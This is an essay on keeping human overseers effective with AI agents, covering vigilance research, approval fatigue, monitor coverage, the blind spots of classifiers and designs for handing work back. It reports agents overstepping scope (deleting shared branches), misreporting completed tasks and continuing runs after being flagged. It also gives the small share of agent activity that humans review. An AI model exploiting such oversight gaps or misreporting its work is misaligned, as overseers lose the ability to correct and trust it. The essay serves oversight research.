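Watching the automation doesn't keep people prepared either. Bainbridge cites vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". And if a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person can't check each decision as it happens. They can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, and the same is true of someone watching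 a coding agent work.

### Experiments on being out of the loop

A person is out of the loop when they have stopped following a process they may have to control. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the effects of this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that gives advice or makes decisions in a specialist field. Their control ranged from making every decision themselves to leaving every decision to the system. The expert system then failed, and people had to decide without it.

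After the automation failed, people took longer to decide in the conditions where their situation awareness was low. Those who had kept some control lost less awareness than those who had given it all up. People still knew the basic facts; the automation mainly reduced their understanding of the situation. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was the shift from actively working out decisions to passively receiving them. If so, an agent's user could read every line of output and still understand less than someone who had done the work.

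Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, compared ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. In half of the ten-minute trials, the automation handed control back three times, for a minute each time. While the automation was working, students eliminated the most boxes when they did the planning and the computer helped to carry out the plans. But Endsley, summarising results for the same ten levels in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, reports that people recovered most slowly from a failure when they could queue tasks in advance. Giving an agent a long list of jobs before leaving the desk is similar.

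Other experiments have had mixed results on whether being in control helps people notice a failure, and *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews both sides. In one study, people detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they did the engine task manually, but less than 40% when they monitored a system that did it for them. People also noticed fewer failures when the automation was more reliable. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls this kind of problem the automation conundrum, in which operators become less aware and less able to take over as a system becomes more reliable.

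In a 1977 experiment, however, 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no view outside, and they missed failures only in the part of the flying they were doing by hand. To explain both results, William Rouse suggested that doing a task helps people notice failures if it provides useful cues and leaves them enough attention to use those cues, but otherwise only adds to their workload. A developer who writes the code may therefore spot a faulty function sooner but miss a problem elsewhere in the project.

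Gawron also describes an experiment that comes closer to testing a loss of skill. Thirty maritime students diagnosed faults with one of two support systems. One required them to enter readings themselves, while the other made the whole diagnosis. Both gave the same advice, but students with the fully automatic system took more incorrect actions. After the researchers removed the support, the students who had entered readings themselves approached problems more systematically. They may have learned a method that the others never practised, so the result is better evidence that automation prevents people from learning a skill than that it erodes one they already have.

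### An hour in a self-driving car

Longer absences have had surprisingly little effect on how fast drivers take over. In Pipkorn and colleagues' experiment, 9.5 extra minutes of automated driving added about half a second, and 50 extra minutes added about the same in an experiment they cite. If the delay grew in proportion to time away, the longer absence should have added about five times as much. The two experiments differ in other ways, but neither suggests that an hour away delays drivers by many seconds.

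These results are compatible with Bainbridge's half-hour limit on vigilance, which applies to people who must notice a rare event unaided. In takeover experiments, an alert tells drivers that the car needs them. People may respond well to an alert after an hour and still be poor at noticing a failure without one. An agent's permission request resembles the takeover alert, but when an agent stalls silently, the person has to notice unaided.

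An hour is also too short to reveal a loss of skill that takes months. The drivers presumably still drove their own cars between experiments, so they had no chance to get out of practice. Many people who use coding agents now write much less code themselves, and a single simulator session can't reproduce that.

### When approving becomes routine

People can stop watching an agent closely without leaving the screen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission prompts.

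A 93% acceptance rate alone doesn't show that users are tired or careless. If 93 of every 100 proposed actions are fine, a perfectly attentive user will accept 93%. To measure fatigue, researchers would need to know how many of the accepted actions the user should have refused, and whether that number rises during the session. Anthropic doesn't report either.

A user could easily approve some of the mistakes. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A user who checked only that the command involved branches would have approved it.

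In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, decides whether to allow each risky action instead of the user. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic considers this a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully. There is no matching figure for human reviewers.

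The classifier calls the user back only after it has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total. This spares the user most of the routine prompts that cause fatigue. But when a request does come, the agent has already been blocked repeatedly and the user hasn't been following its actions. This is close to the problem Bainbridge described, where automation takes over the easy decisions and leaves the hard ones to the person.

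### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents can take costly or irreversible actions that nobody can reliably catch by reviewing the final output, so someone has to supervise the agents while they work. That person must track a long plan, judge each step as an expert would and stay alert through many dull approvals. But people who use AI extensively get less practice at the work itself and at thinking critically about it.

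Mitchell and colleagues add that the agents could get worse too. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, the systems may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely. The paper presents this loop as a possibility but doesn't show that it happens.

The evidence for the main argument varies in quality. The most direct support for a lasting loss of skill comes from medicine. In a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and others (2025), doctors who performed colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths less often after they had begun using AI in other colonoscopies than they had before. The study was observational, so other changes over the same period may have contributed.

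Mitchell and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and others, which found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think for themselves first. The result supports the claim that design affects scrutiny, but the experiment didn't test whether scrutiny declines over months. Another study found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that might only mean they were doing less of the writing at the time.

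The closest evidence on this question comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, which found that experienced developers assumed an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts could let serious errors through. But busy developers may have taken similar shortcuts with colleagues' code, and the study didn't show that working with agents had made them less careful.

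The self-reports are weaker evidence, because people who are content with their tools have less reason to write about them, and nobody can count the errors they failed to notice. The reports include a blog post that calls this kind of oversight "stultifying", an anonymous Reddit post about having to "babysit the outputs", and a doctor's essay about giving up AI note-taking. These writers may well be right that their attention was slipping.

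None of these studies followed people overseeing agents for months to test whether they began to catch fewer errors. Most of the evidence is also about people who use AI, which isn't quite the same as overseeing it. Someone who reviews an agent's work closely might even learn from it.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. They reply that a person using a search engine judges results, whereas a person using an agent must authorize its actions while following a plan in progress. They add that reports of cognitive decline are already appearing and that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt in time.

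The first reply is the strongest, because following a plan over many steps demands more than judging a list of links. The second adds little because it relies on the self-reports and the brain study. The third may be right about the speed of change, but people can adapt in some ways while the technology is still changing. Experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often, which could be a sign of such adaptation. To find out, researchers would have to test whether these users also catch more of the agent's mistakes.

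### More to review, and harder questions

Even a reviewer who stays sharp can have too much to review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses figures from AI companies to examine how they are giving their own research and development to agents. The paper uses "handoff" to mean a transfer from people to agents, the opposite of a hand-back. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems, published it in November.

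Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, people review roughly one transcript in every one to two million. OpenAI's figures imply that people review between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding runs.

Such a small share could be enough if the monitors reliably picked out the cases that matter. But at Anthropic, AI models also filter and summarize the transcripts before staff see them, so reviewers partly depend on AI to learn what happened. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how well human reviewers catch what the monitors miss. They propose planting known flaws in agents' work and measuring how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers.

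They also describe an incident at OpenAI that resembles a slow takeover. A monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Most of the delay therefore came after the review began. It would be useful to know whether the reviewer needed those hours to understand the run or to get it stopped, because only time spent understanding it would count as orientation time.

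The work is also becoming more abstract. Between February and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its Claude models rose from less than 1% to 26%. "Led" means the AI completes most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve. Pistillo and colleagues expect that once agents also set research priorities, people may lose sight of which goals the agents are pursuing and why. Reviewers can test code, but they have no quick way to test whether an agent has chosen the right research question. They may have little choice but to approve what sounds reasonable or ask another agent.

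### What going back and forth can repair

The person who returns may have lost track of the current state of the work, lost the habit of scrutinizing it, or lost the underlying skill. Endsley treats poor vigilance and misplaced trust as causes of lost situation awareness. Separating the habit of scrutiny from situation awareness is useful here because a user can know exactly what an agent proposes and still approve it without thinking.

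Interleaving works best for restoring knowledge of the current state. Each look adds to what the person knows, and someone who has time can keep looking until the situation makes sense. Drivers may need about ten seconds for this, while Bainbridge's operators took a quarter of an hour or more. Most users of agents will probably need a time between these, depending on how much they have to read.

But people recover only the information they think to look for. Endsley describes the 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, in which an experienced crew entered the wrong navigation point and the aircraft turned off course. The crew took more than a minute to notice and several more to work out what had happened. They then turned back towards the right course but kept descending, apparently unaware of how close the ground was. Similarly, a user who goes back and forth between an email and an agent's log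 could find out why one test failed but never check what the agent deleted.

Interleaving may help less with the habit of scrutiny, because it gives people time to look but no reason to be suspicious. A user who has approved 200 harmless commands may look at the next one three times and still expect it to be harmless. The extra looks could help if one of them reveals something odd, since the user then has time to think before clicking. The driving experiments can't settle this, because the road was empty and a more careful driver would have had nothing to catch.

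Interleaving after a request can't restore a lost skill. A programmer who has forgotten how to find a memory leak won't remember by looking at the agent's log more often. Bainbridge recommends practice, either by taking manual control for a short period each shift or by using a simulator. The spells of driving in Dillmann and colleagues' experiment were a small-scale version of those manual periods, and the drivers who had them took over better.

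A loss of skill also makes the other two losses harder to repair. An expert can tell from a few lines which part of a log matters, but someone whose expertise has faded has to read more and may still miss the error. A time budget based on today's users could therefore become too short even if agents' output did not grow. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have. Many of today's developers likewise learned to program before coding agents existed, so studies of them may overestimate how well their successors will cope.

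Researchers could separate the three losses by offering help in stages. They would ask users to approve a plan with a planted fault, then give those who missed it a full account of the run. If users still missed it, the researchers would tell them the plan had a fault. A user who found the fault after reading the account had probably lost track of the work, and one who found it only after the warning had probably not been scrutinizing the plan. A user who never found it probably lacked the skill, and more time to go back and forth would not have helped.

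## Ways for an agent to hand control back

The designer of an AI agent has to choose when the agent asks the user to take over and what it shows them. The two switching models suggest different choices. If people leave their own work once and then turn to the agent, the agent should make one clear request, give a complete briefing and wait while they read. If people go back and forth between their work and the agent before taking over, the agent should warn them early, let them finish what they are doing and show information they can take in at a glance.

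Drivers interleave more when they have more time, but the simulator experiments found no clear benefit to their driving. A design that encourages interleaving therefore needs separate evidence that it helps people make better decisions.

### When to interrupt

McFarlane (1999), in *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, uses an imaginary car to explain four ways to time an interruption. A robotic driver steers the car while its human supervisor talks to a passenger.

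- **Immediate:** the robot interrupts at once and insists on an answer.
- **Negotiated:** the robot announces that it needs the supervisor, who decides when to deal with it.
- **Mediated:** the robot contacts the supervisor's handheld digital assistant, which decides when and how the robot may interrupt.
- **Scheduled:** the robot may interrupt only at set times, such as every 15 minutes.

McFarlane compared the four methods in an experiment with 36 people. Altmann and Trafton appear to cite this experiment when they discuss the value of controlling one's own interruptions. Participants played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from a building. In each trial of four and a half minutes, 59 diplomats jumped and 80 small matching problems arrived. In each problem, the player had to match shapes by colour or by form. The game kept running while an open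 problem hid it.

The immediate method opened each problem as soon as it arrived. The negotiated method flashed the screen for 0.15 seconds and let the player choose when to open the problem. The mediated method usually held problems back until few diplomats were in the air, and the scheduled method released them every 25 seconds.

| | Immediate | Negotiated | Mediated | Scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
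| Diplomats saved | Middle | Most | Middle | Fewest |
| Switches between tasks | Most | Middle | Middle | Fewest |
| Wrong matches | Most | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Delay before finishing a match | Shortest | Longer | Longer | Longer |

Players who controlled the timing did best at the game, but they put off the matching problems, sometimes for a long time, and left more of them undone than with the immediate method. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, concludes that negotiation is the best method overall, but that immediate interruption is better when small differences in how promptly people respond are critical.

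The result gives some support to designing for interleaving, because only the negotiated method let players leave a queue of problems half finished, return to the game and come back to the queue later. With the other methods, they had to clear the queue before returning to the game. But negotiation also let players choose when to start, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two freedoms. A player who waited for a quiet moment and then solved every problem in one go would have been switching sequentially.

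The game also made interruptions unusually harmful, because a diplomat could fall while the player was matching shapes. A report doesn't get worse while its writer is away, so someone working at a desk may gain less from controlling when interruptions happen. How much a delay matters depends on the agent's situation. If the agent has stopped safely, its user can negotiate when to respond, and a permission request that stays on the screen already works this way. But if a shop's website is down, the agent should interrupt immediately.

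Mediation would suit an agent that can tell when its user has reached a natural breakpoint. *A framework for context-sensitive coordination of human interruptions in human-computer interaction* reports that people resumed their main task significantly faster when a computer chose when to interrupt them. McFarlane repeats an objection from earlier research, that the user then has to supervise the mediator as well. A schedule is simpler and would suit an agent that collects small questions while it works on something else. McFarlane's 25-second schedule may have done so badly because it was not tied to what was happening in the game, but office workers could choose their own times.

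### Warning people before the decision arrives

A pre-alert is a form of negotiation that starts before the agent needs an answer. The evidence from cars is encouraging but mixed. Staged requests helped drivers understand the situation at freeway exits. But in Schwarz and colleagues' study, the largest group of drivers waited for the last alert, and Pampel and colleagues found only a modest gain from much longer notice.

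Research outside driving also offers some support. McFarlane cites 1991 research by Mary Czerwinski and others, who found brief warnings of an interruption useful. His own experiment can't confirm this because he deliberately left out advance warnings.

A car can often predict a takeover from a map. An agent may be able to predict one when its plan includes a step that needs the user, but many problems appear only when a command fails. If the prediction is wrong, the warning interrupts the user for nothing, and if it is right, the user is interrupted twice, first by the warning and then by the handover. An early warning is therefore most useful when the decision takes some preparation and waiting for the answer would be a serious problem, neither of which is true of a request to create a folder.

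If the agent gives a warning, it should state the decision and roughly how much time remains. Nagaraju and colleagues' pre-alert did not give the time remaining. A user who knows that ten minutes remain can judge whether there is time to finish a section.

### Sidekick: a glance while away, a replay on return

Sidekick, a prototype for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, combines ideas from both models. Before building it, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 people who used AI tools. Twelve turned to other work while the tool handled long or complex jobs, and some of them kept switching windows to check its progress.

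While the agent works in the background, Sidekick keeps a small window on top of the user's own work, showing a one-sentence summary, a small screenshot and a colour. A second AI model compares the screen before and after each action to judge whether the action worked. The window starts green and turns yellow after four failed actions in a row, orange after seven and red after nine, when Sidekick pauses the agent.

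When the user comes back, Sidekick replays what the agent did, using screenshots and a spoken summary timed to match them. The agent stays paused until the replay ends. If the user then stays to watch, Sidekick reads the agent's reasoning aloud and marks each click on the screen.

The coloured window fits the interleaving model. It mainly supports periodic checking, because users look at it before the agent has asked for anything, and yellow and orange also work as pre-alerts that the agent may soon need help. The replay fits sequential switching because it gives the user a complete briefing and keeps the work from changing in the meantime.

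Chang and colleagues tested Sidekick with 30 people, who did two-digit sums while an agent copied three columns of 16 scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers instructed the agent to make two random errors in each column. Participants gained one point for a correct sum and lost one for a wrong one. They gained three points for a correct spreadsheet entry and lost 12 for a wrong one.

Each person completed eight sessions of eight minutes. In two they did all the work themselves, and in the other six they used each of three displays twice: an ordinary chat window, a chat window with a small text summary that never changed colour, and Sidekick.

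| Average | No agent | Chat | Chat and text summary | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 115.2 | 148.4 | 138.6 | 162.4 |
| Spreadsheet score | – | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
| Spreadsheet errors | – | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Switches between tasks | – | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Time checking the agent, per switch | – | 12.8 s | 10.5 s | 8.6 s |
| Overall workload rating | 63.8 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 54.1 |

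People left significantly fewer errors in the spreadsheet with Sidekick than with either of the other displays. Their total score was also significantly higher than with the text summary, but the difference from plain chat could be due to chance (p = 0.079). The differences in switching and checking time were not significant, so Sidekick seems to have made people's checks more effective without making them more frequent.

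The size of the advantage depends heavily on the scoring. Correcting a wrong entry was worth 15 points, so the 1.2 fewer errors with Sidekick than with chat explain about 18 of the 19.5 extra spreadsheet points. Subtracting the spreadsheet score from the total leaves about 64 points for arithmetic with Sidekick and about 70 with the other displays. That difference was not significant either, but it suggests that the extra information may have slightly lowered arithmetic scores. One participant complained of "too many things going on" and preferred plain chat.

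The experiment tested all of Sidekick's features together, so it can't show whether the glances or the replay helped more. Participants tended to credit the glances, and 21 said the colours made the agent's state clear and helped them step in. But the window changed colour only after four failed actions in a row, so the two planted errors in a column may not have triggered a change. People may have found those errors through the replay or by checking the cells themselves. To separate the two features, researchers would have to give some people only the coloured window and others only the replay.

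The text summary did no better than plain chat, although it too sat beside the sums. Participants found it hard to read while calculating, and one thought the unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine". Information can be short and always visible but still hard to take in at a glance. Sidekick could have the same problem with a more reliable agent, because people may stop checking a window that has been green for weeks.

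Participants spent only about ten seconds on each check, which is enough to compare a few cells with a list, but they would need much longer to judge a rewritten program. Sidekick's replay might shorten that review by showing the important steps, but Chang and colleagues haven't tested it on such work.

### Stopping for a choice

Sidekick pauses an agent that is failing, but an agent may also need to stop because only the user knows what they want. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, gave four blind and low-vision people a browser agent for a week. The agent reported completing 484 tasks but did only 189 correctly. In 182 of the others, the user's instruction had left a choice open and the agent hadn't asked about it. For example, one person wanted the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several at the same price without mentioning the rest. The researchers went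 through some of the tasks with the participants and found that in 95% of such cases the participants hadn't known there was a choice.

Morae, the agent that Peng and colleagues then built, goes through these checks before each step:

1. If an action that would reveal the options is still to be done, such as sorting products by price, it does that first.
2. It checks whether the instruction still leaves a choice open. If not, it carries on.
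3. If there is a choice but it lacks the details to explain the options, it gathers more.
4. Once it has the details, it pauses and shows the options.

This order would be useful whichever way people switch, because an agent that gathers the details first can ask a question that the user can answer immediately. If the agent stops as soon as it is uncertain, the user has to do the research.

Knowing when to pause is still difficult for agents. On 256 test tasks, half of which needed a pause, about 60% of Morae's pauses came at the right step, and it made about 70% of the pauses it should have made. OpenAI's Operator, a commercial browser agent, scored about 59% on both measures. But on tasks that needed no pause, Morae completed 44.8% and Operator 55.5%. Newer models may pause more accurately, but designers will still have to choose between more unnecessary pauses and more missed ones.

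In a trial, ten blind and low-vision people completed an average of 5.5 tasks with Morae and 3.9 with Operator. With Morae, they also made more choices that matched their preferences, but they took longer (129 seconds compared with 87), mainly because they were making the choices themselves. One participant wanted users to be able to set how often the agent pauses. Nobody had other work to do during the trial, so it can't show how Morae's pauses affect someone who is busy.

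Asking about every open choice would soon tire people out, so designers also need to consider how serious a mistake would be. Singapore's model governance framework for AI agents recommends human approval when the stakes are high, when an action can't be reversed, when the agent behaves unusually, and when it reaches a limit the user has set. Buying the wrong flavour of sparkling water meets none of the first three conditions, but a user who cares about flavour could set a limit. Designers can also relax approvals for a type of action once the agent has proved reliable at it.

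An agent that stops at chosen points is also less work to supervise than one people must watch for the whole run. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people supervised an agent live on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked consent boxes. Supervision helped the agent avoid more of these tricks, but it narrowed people's attention and increased their mental workload. Feng and colleagues point out that the watch mode some agents use on sensitive sites keeps interrupting the user if it comes on too often, and that it can't guarantee that someone looking at the screen is paying attention.

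### Giving the work back

After answering, the user returns to their own work and the agent continues. The agent may misunderstand the new instruction, so the user has a reason to keep watching it for a while, like a driver who has just given control back to the car.

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested six AI models on 165 web tasks in which a simulated user changed the instructions partway through by adding a requirement, withdrawing one or correcting a mistake. When the user added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 50% of the tasks within ten actions of the change and 55% within 30. The weakest completed about 23% within 30.

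The change hardly affected the number of actions, but the models wrote more. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 44% more text on average, and Opus 8% more. Zou and colleagues compared the interrupted runs with uninterrupted ones that received only the original, incomplete instruction, so the results show that the models used the new information, but not how much worse they did than if they had received it at the start.

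Most of the successful runs finished within about ten actions of the change, so a user who redirects an agent on a similar task could return to their own work and check back after about ten actions. This is not a general rule, because the tasks were fairly short and the models date from 2025.

An agent can also lose its place when it does other work before continuing. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coding agents on two versions of 200 programming tasks. In one version, the agent worked on a task without interruption, and in the other it had to alternate between that task and four other unfinished ones from the same project. The agents kept a separate copy of the code for each task, so their partial work was safe.

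Every agent completed fewer tasks when it had to alternate. The drop ranged from 6 to 15 percentage points and averaged 11.5. Claude Opus 5's completion rate, for example, fell from 53.5% to 41.5%. In the run records, agents confused the requirements of different tasks and lost track of what they still had to do.

An added program recovered most or all of the loss in the two models tested with it. It selected the parts of the conversation that belonged to the current task and kept a short summary of the task's goal, progress and remaining work. With it, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rose from 31.5% to 47.0% on the alternating version, about the same as its 46.5% without interruptions. GLM-5.3 rose from 43.0% to 48.5%, compared with 49.0% without interruptions.

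These losses came from doing other tasks in the same conversation, so they needn't occur when an agent only waits for an answer. They matter more if the user gives the same agent another job during the wait. Using a separate conversation for that job would probably avoid much of the confusion, though *Switch-SWE* didn't test this.

If the user changed something after taking over, the agent also needs to know what changed. Feng and colleagues note that designers have to work out how to undo actions safely and what should happen after a takeover. The user could write the agent a short note with their decision, any changes they made and the earlier instructions that still apply. This should take little extra effort, because the user has just read the agent's briefing.

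### One decision, handed back two ways

Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer records to a new database while its user writes a report. At 2:00 the agent detects that in about ten minutes it will reach 300 customers who appear twice, with different addresses. The user has to decide which address to keep. The agent's briefing is 950 words long and takes about four minutes to read at an average speed.

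| Time | One complete request | Early warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The agent keeps copying, and the user keeps writing. | A note beside the report announces a decision about 300 duplicate customers in ten minutes. The user glances at it and keeps writing. |
| 2:05 | No change. | The user finishes a paragraph, spends a minute on three sample records and returns to the report. |
| 2:08 | No change. | The user finishes a section and starts reading the briefing. |
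| 2:10 | The agent stops and sends the briefing. The user carries on to the end of a section. | The agent stops. The user is halfway through the briefing. |
| 2:12 | The user starts reading. | The user answers. |
| 2:16 | The user answers. | The agent has been working again for four minutes. |

The agent waits six minutes if it sends one complete request and two if it sends an early warning. With the early warning, though, the user spends an extra minute on the samples and leaves the report twice instead of once. The times are invented, and a real user might ignore the warning or read the briefing faster after seeing the samples.

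If nothing depends on those four minutes, the single request is probably better because it disturbs the report less. The agent might not even need to stop, since it could set the 300 customers aside, copy everyone else and include the question in a batch at 3:00, which would be McFarlane's scheduled method.

A deadline can make an early warning better than a single request. If the shop is going to switch off the old database at 2:15, a user who gets the single request answers a minute too late unless they leave the report mid-section. With the early warning, they answer three minutes before the deadline. This case is similar to the roadworks, and it is where the driving research is most useful. The early warning still depends on a good estimate from the agent. If the agent reaches the duplicates at 2:04 instead of 2:10, the user won't have looked at anything yet.

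An agent can also combine the two designs. It could give the early warning at 2:00 and still stop at 2:10 with a complete briefing, so a user who ignored the warning would lose only time.

Suppose the user decides to keep the newer address unless the customer has an order on the way. The agent could restate the rule, apply it to ten customers and show the results beside the report before changing the other 290. The user could check the ten addresses in a few glances between sentences. If the agent also kept the discarded addresses until the end of the day, the user could still correct a mistake they had missed.
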